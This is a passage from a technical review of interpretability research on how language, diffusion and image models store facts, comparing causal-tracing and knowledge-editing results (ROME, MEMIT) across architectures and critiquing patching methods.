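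The team also found that many of the prompts reveal the answer. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and in nearly all of those the model had to name the company that makes a product whose name begins with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Ortu and colleagues had reported that factual information sits at the subject's position in the early layers. That pattern disappeared on prompts about arts and entertainment, where the name rarely reveals the answer. Strengthening the two heads made the factual answer win in only three subject areas (vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms). In the rest, the copied word still won most of the time.

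The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the heads. When the team replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 Small gave the factual answer in 49.8% of cases without any internal changes. Adding the change to the heads raised the figure to 94%, but only among cases in which the model gave one of the two expected answers. Over 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts now produced some other word, so the model gave the factual answer to about 64% of all the prompts.

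These prompts come from CounterFact, which most tracing studies also use, so the problem may affect other studies too. If the subject is "Microsoft Office 2007", a model can produce "Microsoft" by copying part of the name, and a trace would then show where the model reads the name instead of where it recalls a fact. Choe and colleagues required only that a model complete a fact correctly, which it can do on these prompts by copying. The difference between Qwen and the other models also appeared with their single-token subjects, which avoid most of the problem because a one-token name is unlikely to contain both a company and a product. Even so, it would be simple to drop these prompts and trace the models again.

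### One study at 70 billion parameters

The largest model in any of this work is Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, chose it to test whether methods developed on small models still work on a large one. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge. Their 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla picked the right letter 26% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, while the 70-billion version was right 68% of the time.

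To answer such a question, a model must work out which answer is right, then produce its letter. Lieberum and colleagues examined only the second step. They calculated how much each head and MLP directly raised the score of the correct letter, and found that 45 of the 5,200 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they copied the activity of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question, so the components do carry the choice of letter.

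Explaining what the components compute was harder. Some heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output, and on ordinary questions their behaviour roughly fits the description "find the nth item in the list". When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, a reduced version of the heads based on that description recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers as labels, the model itself did badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. So the tools for finding important components worked at 70 billion parameters, but the resulting explanation applied to little beyond the question format used to develop it.

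None of this tests where Chinchilla stores facts. Lieberum and colleagues explicitly left knowledge retrieval to later work and chose six subjects on which the model did well. The largest dense model in these studies whose factual recall has been traced is therefore still GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model that Meng and colleagues studied in 2022.

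## Tracing and editing in models with other architectures or training

Every model traced in the previous section processes text from left to right, through layers that each contain attention and a single MLP. Researchers have since tried tracing and editing models that lack one or more of these features, which helps show what the early site depends on. For example, if a model without MLPs also recalls facts at the subject's last token, MLPs can't be the reason recall happens there.

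### Mamba, a model without attention or MLPs

Mamba is a state-space model. Whereas a transformer looks back at earlier tokens whenever it processes a new one, Mamba keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token, which takes less computation on long texts. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared the largest Mamba model, Mamba-2.8b, with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size.

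Each Mamba layer consists of one block, which adds this output to the hidden state:

o = W_o · (s ⊗ g)

The symbol ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector s carries information from earlier tokens, roughly as attention does. It depends on a matrix W_a, which prepares each token's contribution to the running summary. The vector g depends only on the current token, through a matrix W_g, and gates the entries of s. No part of the block corresponds neatly to an MLP.

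To trace facts in Mamba, Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped the subject of each prompt instead of adding noise. For example, they replaced Michael Jordan with Pelé in "Michael Jordan professionally played" and then restored states from the original prompt one at a time. Noise can produce internal states that don't occur in normal use, whereas a swap keeps the input as ordinary text. Across 400 facts, restoring hidden states had strong effects in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token and in the late layers at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues found the same two sites in GPT-2 XL.

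Mamba has an early site, but no component of its block matters only there. In Pythia-2.8b, by contrast, the MLP outputs mattered at the early site and not at the late one. In Mamba, restoring s helped only at the late site, as with attention in GPT models, while restoring the whole output o helped at both sites. The gate g came closest to the MLP pattern, with more effect at the early site than the late one, but its effects were very weak.

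ROME can still be applied to Mamba because it only needs a matrix that maps keys to values, and each Mamba layer has three candidates. The researchers tried all three at every layer on the first 2,000 records of CounterFact. Each matrix scored well over a range of early to middle layers, and W_o scored best overall. Edits to W_a generalized poorly to paraphrases in the early layers, and edits to W_g failed abruptly at some middle layers. For W_o and W_g, generalization fell after about layer 43, close to layer 46, where the hidden state at the last subject token stops having much effect. The gate's trace looks most like an MLP's, so choosing a matrix by that resemblance would have led to W_g, which was less reliable than W_o.

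One method for studying transformers did not transfer well to Mamba. Blocking the attention between two tokens in a transformer stops one from reading the other. Mamba mixes all earlier tokens into a running summary, so Sen Sharma and colleagues could only hide a token from everything after it, by replacing its contribution with an average. Hiding the subject hurt performance in the early layers, which presumably use it to put the name together, and in layers 43 to 48, which seem to carry information about the subject to later tokens. This fits what other researchers have found in GPT models, but the method can't show what the last token itself reads, because it also disturbs all the tokens in between.

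Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that left-to-right reading itself produces the early site. In a model that reads this way, the whole name first becomes available at its last token, so that token is a natural place to look up the associated facts. They expect future left-to-right models to show the same pattern, whatever their components. One Mamba model is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the claim could be tested on models that read in both directions. These have the whole name available at every token, so lookup should be less concentrated at the last one.

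### Masked diffusion models, which read in both directions

During training, a masked diffusion model receives text with a random share of its tokens replaced by mask tokens, and it learns to predict all the missing tokens from the context on both sides. To generate text, it starts from a row of masks and repeatedly fills in the positions where it is most confident until no masks remain.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares two such models with GPT-style models of the same depth and similar size. It pairs LLaDA-8B, which was trained from scratch, with Llama-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights Dream started from. LLaDA is the better test of whether the early site requires left-to-right training, because Dream could have inherited its site from Qwen.

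The main change to the tracing procedure was to add eight masks to the end of each prompt and measure the answer's probability at the first mask, because a diffusion model predicts masked tokens rather than the next token. Both LLaDA and Dream had an early site in the same place as their partners, in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Knocking out MLP layers and using a gradient-based method also indicated this region.

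However, the effect was much weaker. Tracing tends to give stronger effects on facts a model is sure of, so the researchers compared facts with similar probabilities in the clean run. The table shows the peak recovery at the early site, as a percentage of the probability lost to noise, for three of their nine probability ranges.

| Probability in the clean run | Llama-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
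|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78 | 14 | 77 | 35 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

The diffusion models had the lower peak in all nine ranges. The researchers conclude that these models spread recall over more layers and positions. That may be right, but the noise also does more damage in a model that attends in both directions. It affects every token in LLaDA, not just the subject and later tokens as in a GPT-style model, so a single restored state has more damage to offset.

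LLaDA's early site counts against the idea that the last subject token matters only because of left-to-right reading. DiffuGPT-m, a smaller model (355 million parameters) made by converting GPT-2 Medium to masked diffusion, gives that idea some support. Its strongest effect is at the first subject token, while GPT-2 Medium's is at the last, so the conversion seems to have moved the peak.

### Edits that fail on longer answers

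The researchers edited facts with MEMIT, which finds a target vector much as ROME does but spreads the change over several MLP layers and can write hundreds of facts at once. In a diffusion model, anything after the subject, including the masks, can affect the key at the last subject token. They therefore placed one mask after the prompt for each token of the new answer and computed both the key and the target vector from that input.

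They wrote 500 CounterFact facts into each model in one batch. An edit counted as effective only if the generated text contained the new object, a stricter test than the 2022 comparison of two probabilities. Efficacy was 0.91 for LLaDA and 0.97 for Dream, against 0.99 for Llama and 1.00 for Qwen. Edits worked best at the last subject token, even in DiffuGPT-m. The 2022 contrast with constrained fine-tuning also reappeared in LLaDA. Fine-tuning had an efficacy of 0.99, but its edits carried over to only 28% of paraphrases, compared with 56% for MEMIT.

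However, about 98% of the target objects in CounterFact are a single token, and results differed for longer answers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tests these with KAMEL, a set of facts drawn from Wikidata, using 200 facts for each combination of answer length and model. The "corrected" columns below show results after a change to the editing method.

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen | Dream | Dream, corrected |
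|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | – | 1.00 | 0.97 | – |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

Suppose an edit is meant to change Lionel Messi's team to Inter Miami. MEMIT optimizes a vector so that the model predicts both "Inter" and "Miami" while both positions are masked. But when the model generates text, it fills in one of the two first and then predicts the other from a half-filled answer, which the edit was not optimized for. GPT-style models avoid this problem because MEMIT optimizes each token of the answer given the tokens before it, and the model generates them in the same order.

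The researchers tested this explanation on LLaDA. They took edits for which the model predicted every token correctly when the whole answer was masked, then filled in the first token. In 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the length of the answer, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong. The failed outputs also look like edits that only partly succeeded. When the new answer was "trance", which LLaDA splits into "tr" and "ance", it sometimes wrote "dance" and sometimes "trit".

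The correction fills in a random selection of the answer's tokens at each optimization step, so that the vector also works for partly filled answers. The edited layers and the formula for the weight change stay the same. The corrected version also ran for more steps, four times as many on LLaDA, but this explains only a small part of the gain. The extra steps alone raised efficacy on four-token answers from 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.73 for the full correction. Even after the correction, edits with four-token answers carried over to only 36% of paraphrases in LLaDA and 60% in Dream.

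The failure came from how the editor chose its target vector, not from where the facts were stored. A researcher who had tried only long answers might have concluded that LLaDA stores its facts somewhere else.

### Multilingual models

mT5, a multilingual model from Google, has two stacks of layers. Its encoder also reads the whole input in both directions, and its decoder writes the output, drawing on the encoder through extra attention layers called cross-attention. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, traced a version of mT5 with 3.7 billion parameters and two multilingual models built like GPT, EuroLLM (9 billion) and XGLM (7.5 billion).

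They used facts in English and ten other languages, and kept only those that a model completed correctly. For EuroLLM, this left 2,332 facts in English, 308 in Korean, and too few to analyse in Japanese, Hebrew and Persian. They restored 12% of a model's layers at a time instead of a fixed ten layers, which makes models of different depths easier to compare. They based their main conclusions on logits because probabilities seemed to exaggerate the importance of some tokens.

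EuroLLM had an early MLP site at the last subject token, much like GPT-2 XL. In mT5, the site extended through all the encoder layers, and the first subject token mattered almost as much as the last. This is roughly what we would expect if the last token stands out in other models because they process text from left to right. XGLM had no early site in its MLP or attention layers, even for English. Since XGLM processes text from left to right, it is a counterexample to the prediction that every such model will have an early site. Multilingual training alone can't explain the missing site, because EuroLLM is also multilingual and has one.

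At the late site, attention dominates in GPT-2 XL, but in all three multilingual models the late MLPs had strong effects too. To see which components produce the answer, Fierro and colleagues applied the logit lens to each component's output at the last token and checked whether the top word was the final answer. In EuroLLM and XGLM, the MLPs produced the answer for most languages, often before any attention layer did. For English, attention dominated, as in GPT-2 XL. In mT5, the answer came mostly from cross-attention. So the 2022 account of the late site may hold for English in particular and not for multilingual models in general.

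In another experiment, Fierro and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of an English prompt and inserted it while the model processed a prompt in another language about a different subject. States from one range of layers carried over only the relation, such as "is the capital of", and states from later layers also carried over the output language. The model could then apply the relation to the subject of the second prompt. They conclude that the representation of the subject is largely independent of language, while the final step of producing the answer is not.

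If they are right, an edit at the early site in English might change the answer in other languages too, but they did not edit any models. They argue that editors should target the late MLPs as well as the early ones. Their results don't establish this, since ROME works in GPT-2 XL without changing the late attention layers that read the fact out. Settling the question would require editing EuroLLM and testing the edits in several languages.

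### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts. At every layer, a component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring few. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what these experts return:

v = r₁W₁k₁ + r₂W₂k₂ + …

Here r₁ is the router's weight for the first selected expert, W₁ is that expert's second matrix, and k₁ is its key. Each expert computes its own key from the same input, so the layer contains many separate memories, while a dense model's layer contains one.

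*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* tests whether a single expert can account for the recovery of a fact. The researchers added noise to the subject in CounterFact prompts and restored the combined output of one layer's experts. They used 128 prompts to choose the best layer and the best expert in it, and another 128 to measure the effects. To isolate an expert, they computed how its contribution differed between the clean and noisy runs and added only that difference to the noisy run. The gains below are increases in the true object's logit relative to a false object's.

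| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 128 | 8 |
| Experts used per token | 8 | 2 |
| Selected layer | 44 | 19 |
| Gain from restoring all the layer's experts | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Gain from restoring the selected expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Selected expert's lead over other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, expert 69, one of 128, produced 51.4% of the layer's average gain. This gain disappeared when the researchers inserted the expert's contribution from a different fact, so its contribution depends on the fact. The rest of the layer's gain came from elsewhere in the layer, and restoring the expert never made the true object the model's top prediction. The expert's effect was large for facts about which region a place is in (1.240, over six prompts) and close to zero for facts about an artist's genre (0.018, over seven).

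In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active expert, but the pair the router chose beat randomly chosen pairs by 0.303. Facts in Mixtral therefore depend on a combination of experts, and no single expert matters across many facts.

Expert 69 is unlikely to store particular facts, partly because of how the researchers chose it. To avoid flukes, they considered only experts that were active in at least half of the first 128 prompts, which excluded any expert that handles only a few facts.

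The study also restores experts only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The 2022 claim about MLPs concerns the last token of the subject, several words earlier. The study therefore tests the late site in mixture-of-experts models but not the early site.

### Editing experts

Two research groups have adapted locate-then-edit methods to mixture-of-experts models. In *MoEEdit*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) identify three obstacles. Updating every expert takes a lot of computation, because a layer can have up to 128 matrices to change. The layer also combines the experts' outputs, so a method can't edit each expert independently. If the router gives an expert a weight of 0.2, only a fifth of any change in that expert's output reaches the output of the layer.

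The remaining obstacle is that an edit changes the hidden state that the next layer's router receives, so the router may send the token to different experts. Gu and colleagues measure the similarity between the two selections by dividing the number of experts selected both before and after the edit by the number selected in either case. If one of eight selected experts changes, the similarity is 7/9, or about 0.78.

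Their editor limits the problem by restricting how each expert's matrix may change. They collect the keys that the expert receives on a sample of prompts whose answers should stay the same, and allow only changes that have almost no effect on the expert's output for those keys. The input to the next router then also stays nearly constant on these prompts. This protects other prompts only to the extent that they produce similar keys. To save computation, the editor updates one expert at a time while holding the others fixed. Gu and colleagues report that it clearly outperforms editors adapted from dense models on CounterFact and zsRE.

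Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, began with a more direct adaptation of MEMIT. The obvious way to update all the experts together requires inverting a matrix whose size is the number of experts times the length of a key, which is far too large. They used an algebraic identity to replace it with a matrix whose size is the number of edited facts. With Ψ for the edited facts' keys, stacked over all experts and weighted by the router, R for the gaps between the desired and current outputs, and λ for a constant that keeps the change small, the update is

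Δ = R (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹ Ψᵀ

For 500 edits, the matrix to invert is 500 by 500, however many experts the layer has.

This made the computation feasible, but the edits fell well short of what MEMIT achieves on dense models. Maksimov and colleagues attribute this to the formula treating all the experts as one long matrix, which ignores the structure of their weights. Another possible cause is that the failed version used the keys from the last edited layer for every layer, whereas MEMIT normally recomputes them at each layer it edits. Experts in different layers are unrelated, even if they have the same number, so this shortcut could put changes in the wrong places. But the shortcut can't be enough on its own to make the edits fail, because their final method also uses it. That method also restricts the update to a simpler pattern shared across experts, and they report that it matches strong competitors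 at up to six times the speed.

These papers show that researchers can rewrite facts by changing experts, as long as the editing method accounts for the router. As with ROME, successful edits are weak evidence about where the facts were stored.

### Models after further training

Besides the result for Llama-3.1-8B on cities, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compares base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B. It also includes versions of Llama and Mistral that had received only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses.

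For each model, the researchers mapped where swapping hidden states changes whether the model classifies a statement as true or false. They used seven sets of statements, including ones about numbers and Spanish vocabulary. In 27 of 28 comparisons, the base model's map and the further-trained model's map had a correlation between 0.967 and 0.999. One of the seven sets consisted of facts taken from the fine-tuning data, and its maps matched as closely as the others. The exception was the fine-tuned Mistral model on negated sentences about Spanish words, with a correlation of −0.08. That model classified most false sentences as true, so there was no real distinction between true and false to trace.

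These correlations overstate the agreement somewhat. Before comparing two maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so positions where both models showed weak effects counted as identical. Individual positions sometimes differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the main regions clearly stayed in the same place.

Further training did change what the models store in these regions. Hidden states copied from a base model into its further-trained version almost always worked, but states copied the other way often failed. The researchers infer that further training preserves the base model's representations and adds new ones that the base model can't use. Locations found in a base model may therefore be a good guide to where to look in its instruct version, but an intervention designed on the instruct version may not work on the base model. The study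 swaps whole hidden states, though, so it can't show whether the early MLP layers in particular keep their role.

### Image models

A text-to-image model also needs facts, such as who the British monarch is when a prompt asks for a picture of the monarch. In models such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A second network, the UNet, takes in these vectors through cross-attention layers as it gradually turns random noise into a picture.

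Earlier work had traced knowledge in Stable Diffusion v1-5 to a single site in its text encoder, the first layer, while effects in the UNet were spread over many layers. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), some of whom had done the earlier work, repeated the tracing on newer models. They found the single text-encoder site again in Stable Diffusion v2-1, but not in the larger SD-XL or in DeepFloyd, which has a different design. In the UNet, only about 5% of SD-XL's layers had an effect, and DeepFloyd had no strong site.

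Basu and colleagues think the text encoder explains the difference. The two older models each use a single CLIP encoder. SD-XL combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, which belongs to the same family as mT5. In a model with two encoders, restoring a state in one may not be enough if the other still passes on a damaged version of the prompt.

They then tried another method, LocoGen, which gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers an altered prompt and the rest the original, then checks whether the picture changes accordingly. If giving those few layers "a painting" instead of "in the style of Van Gogh" removes the style, they control it. In SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, a handful starting at layer 45 controlled both style and facts, while a group starting at layer 15 controlled objects. OpenJourney, a fine-tuned model with nearly the same design as Stable Diffusion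 v1-5, had its control layers in the same places, which agrees with the results for instruction-tuned language models.

In DeepFloyd, the layers that controlled a fact depended on the prompt, so giving one location for all facts would be misleading. Layers from 6 onwards controlled who appeared as the British monarch, while the relevant layers for the president of the United States began at 12.

LocoGen also tests something narrower than tracing was meant to test. For facts, the altered prompt directly names the new answer, for example "Joe Biden" in place of "President of the United States". The method therefore finds where the text can change the image, but the knowledge of who holds the office could be in the text encoder or anywhere else before that point.

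The layers it finds are still useful for editing. Basu and colleagues changed the key and value matrices in these layers with a least-squares formula similar to those used for language models. The edits worked in the Stable Diffusion models, including SD-XL, but not in DeepFloyd. They attribute the failure to the assumption that the last subject token holds the important information. T5 reads in both directions, so later tokens also carry information about the subject, and an edit that changes only one token's vector leaves that information in place.

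Reading in both directions can't be the whole explanation, because LLaDA also reads in both directions and most single-token edits at its last subject token succeeded. The editors may matter as much as the models. The image editor maps the old prompt's vector to the new prompt's vector, whereas MEMIT can search for any vector that produces the new answer, including one strong enough to override the information in the other tokens.

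## Tests of the tracing method itself

The choice of tracing procedure may affect the results as much as the choice of model. The studies in the last two sections corrupted the subject tokens in different ways, restored different numbers of layers and measured recovery on different scales. Some of the reported differences between models could therefore come from the tracing procedure.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied these choices one at a time, mostly on GPT-2 XL, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Activation patching means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another, and causal tracing is one form of it.

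### Noise or a different subject

Zhang and Nanda collected 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They damaged each subject in two ways, by adding noise as in the 2022 work and by replacing it with the other prompt's subject. Then they restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time.

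The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with a swap. The peak was two to five times higher with noise for every window size tested, and GPT-2 Large showed a similar gap. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, however, the swap gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four, so there is no fixed correction for the effect of noise.

One likely reason for the gap is that noise creates inputs unlike anything in training, which can disrupt components that only read the damaged information. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 Small on the two-person task. A typical prompt introduces Mary and John, then names John again as the giver, so the next word should be "Mary". A few late heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise on the second "John", they split it between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the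 earlier heads that influence where they attend recovered the model's full preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

This evidence comes from a different task, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the noise results on facts are inflated. Swaps are also biased, because they leave intact whatever the two subjects have in common, such as being a famous building. If the middle MLPs supply general properties like this as well as the particular fact, a swap would understate their role.

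Meng and colleagues had tested other kinds of noise. When they cut the standard deviation to that of ordinary token vectors, a third of their usual setting, the noise did so little damage that there was hardly anything to restore. Uniform noise, and noise matched to the distribution of real token vectors, did enough damage for tracing but gave smaller effects than the published setting. Corrupting the token after the subject, in addition to the subject itself, weakened the effects somewhat but left the early site in place. The type and strength of the corruption seem to change the size of the peak effect more than its location, so peak size is a poor basis for comparing models.

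The early site doesn't depend entirely on noise, since Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped subjects in Mamba instead of adding noise and still found one when they restored whole hidden states. It remains unclear whether swapping subjects would change the balance between MLPs and attention, which is where Choe and colleagues found that Qwen differs from the GPT models. Zhang and Nanda's experiments on facts don't answer this because they restored only MLP outputs.

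### How many layers to restore together

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers at a time because restoring one had so little effect. If the layers worked independently, the effect of restoring several together would equal the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 XL with the original noise and probability measure. The peak effect of restoring layers together was 1.40 times the sum for a window of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

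Zhang and Nanda suggest two possible causes. The layers may carry out a computation together that none of them can do alone, which would fit the 2022 account of recall building up over several layers. Or the window may stop damaged information from entering between one restored layer and the next, in which case the method itself produces part of the peak. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. They advise starting with single layers and using a window only if the individual effects are small.

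A fixed window will also tend to make the peak taller and broader in a shallow model. Scaling the window to each model's depth, as Fierro and colleagues do, avoids this.

### Probability or logit difference

The logit difference is the raw score of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. It can rank the same states differently from probability, because probability does not rise evenly with the logits. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers and the right one starts four logits behind. A gain of two logits raises its probability from 1.8% to 11.9%, or about 10 points. Another two logits raise it to 50%, a gain of about 38 points. Measuring by probability therefore gives more weight to states that bring the right answer close to winning, and states that contribute a little barely show up.

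Zhang and Nanda measured how this affects the claim that recall happens at the last subject token. They summed the MLP effects over all layers at that token and divided the total by the effects at the subject's middle tokens.

| How the subject was damaged | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The choice of measure can change which token looks most important. When the subject is corrupted with noise, the last subject token ranks ahead if effects are measured by probability but behind if they are measured by logit difference. Swapping in a different subject instead makes that token stand out more and the middle layers stand out less. These sums include the first few layers, where GPT-2's first MLP affects the output on any task, so they don't cleanly measure the early site.

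Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because probability can't fall below zero. In the two-person task, GPT-2 Small has two heads known to lower the right name's score. After a swap, the right name's probability was only 0.03, which left little room for it to fall further. The logit difference detected both heads, but the probability measure missed one of them.

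### Which facts pass the filter

Tracing only makes sense for facts a model knows, so every study filters its prompts. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue each CounterFact prompt and kept the text if the model named the right object before any other capitalized word. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0% on the pairs Zhang and Nanda used, compared with 27.0% on Meng and colleagues' prompts.

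None of these studies tested the filter by itself, but there is indirect evidence that it matters. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports stronger recovery on facts that a model predicts with high confidence, so a stricter filter should give taller peaks. Venkatesh's head counts for Pythia-6.9B also changed greatly when the test used only facts that the smaller Pythia models also answered correctly. If each model is tested on its own set of facts, a stronger model is tested on more obscure ones. Using only shared facts avoids this but leaves mostly easy ones. Either way, prompts that contain the answer can pass the filter.

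Averaging over the remaining facts hides how much they differ. When Meng and colleagues restored one hidden state at the last subject token, the best layer for each fact raised the right answer's probability by 11.0 points on average, compared with 8.7 for the best fixed layer. For ten-layer runs of MLP outputs, the best run for each fact gained 15.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the best fixed position. Picking the best of many results always inflates the gain a little, but a gap this large suggests that facts peak in different places. Two models' average peaks could therefore differ partly because researchers tested them on different mixtures of facts.

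### Patches that work through an unused route

Causal tracing restores a component's whole output. Some newer methods identify a single direction in a layer's activations that carries the relevant information, and copy only the part of the activation that lies along it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can succeed in a layer that the model doesn't use for the task.

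The example is a network with three hidden units. It turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore always x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero.

The network's hidden vector is (1, 0, 1) when x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x = 5. Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives an output of 5, as it should. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two units also gives 5. The two runs differ along this direction because of the first unit, and the patch spreads that difference over both units. The hidden vector becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This makes it look as if the first two units carry the input, although the network normally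 passes nothing through them.

A transformer's MLP can contain misleading directions because its internal vector has far more entries than its output. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's output matrix, W, maps at least three quarters of the vector's dimensions to zero. Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along them changed the model's answer, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of each direction that W maps to zero, or when they patched the whole MLP activation. On the two-person task in GPT-2 Small, they found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which hold no learned information.

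The link to ROME comes from comparing what each intervention adds to the layer's output. For an incoming wide vector x, a rank-one edit adds

(bᵀx) a

where a is the vector written as Λ earlier, and b is C⁻¹k′. The patch that Makelov and colleagues compare with it removes from x its component along a vector v, which adds

−(vᵀx) Wv.

The patch matches the ROME edit if Wv points the same way as a, and vᵀx follows −bᵀx across ordinary inputs. The component of v in W's nullspace doesn't affect Wv, so it can be chosen to meet the second condition. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, patches built this way very closely matched the ROME edits. Without the nullspace component, they raised the probability of the new object by less than a thousandth of the possible increase.

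A rank-one edit can therefore succeed by opening a route that the layer did not use before. Makelov and colleagues argue that a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in that layer. They don't object to an editor working this way, since its purpose is to change the model. ROME usually edits layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, which is just outside the range where the match was close, so the argument is slightly weaker for the original edits than for edits at higher layers.

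Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that these patches reveal real facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test for misleading directions is faulty. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third unit's direction produces the output, yet when they removed the ignored part from that direction, the patched output was 1.8 instead of 5.

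That figure depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the remaining direction, which is shorter than one unit. They write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but at unit length the patch gives exactly 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when treated this way, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test works.

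Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch on the two-person task changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that the patch removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, which is a lot for one component among several. Wu and colleagues' objection is weaker for facts, where the patches did change the answer.

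This dispute gives little reason to doubt the traces in the previous two sections, because they restored whole outputs or hidden states. It does matter for edits and for claims that a single direction holds a fact.

### The smallest set of layers that still gives the answer

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which layers have to process a prompt's subject before a model can answer. One prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

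The first step is an operation called lock, which copies the hidden states of "Angela Merkel" at one layer into all the layers above, so that those layers can use the subject but can't process it further. If the model still answers "German", the subject needed no more processing. The earliest layer that passes this test is called the completion layer, which is layer 9 for Merkel.

The isolate operation then tests which layers up to that point are needed. Suppose the candidates are layers 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives Merkel's original token vectors directly, skipping the layers before it, and layer 8 receives the output of layer 4. At the skipped layers, the researchers insert states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English", so any later token that reads the subject there gets Gates's states instead of Merkel's. If the model still outputs "German", it does not need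 the skipped layers.

The search for a full path starts from the token vectors and always makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. For Merkel, a jump to layer 4 preserves "German" but a jump to layer 5 changes it to "English", so the search adds layer 4 to the path. The longest jump from there is to layer 8. The search continues until it reaches the completion layer or until locking the latest output is enough. To look for an alternative path, the researchers repeat the search and let it end at any depth.

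They ran this on 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, each with a one-token answer that the model gets right. Path lengths in the table count the token vectors as one step.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Mean completion layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean path length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
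| Mean length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean completion layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The completion layers are close to the peaks that *Moir* reports for the base versions of these models, layer 4 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen3. *Moir* added noise and measured recovered probability, while lock adds no noise and checks only the model's answer. Their agreement suggests that recall finishes earlier in Llama than in Qwen3, and that the difference is not an artifact of just one method.

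The word "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen3 better than Llama, where two thirds of the paths skip no layers, but "distributed" has better support. In one test, Hochman and colleagues kept the state from the completion layer for all the layers above it and replaced the states below it with those of the counterfactual subject. Llama then failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen3 on 56.1%. For those facts, later tokens also needed the subject's states from earlier layers.

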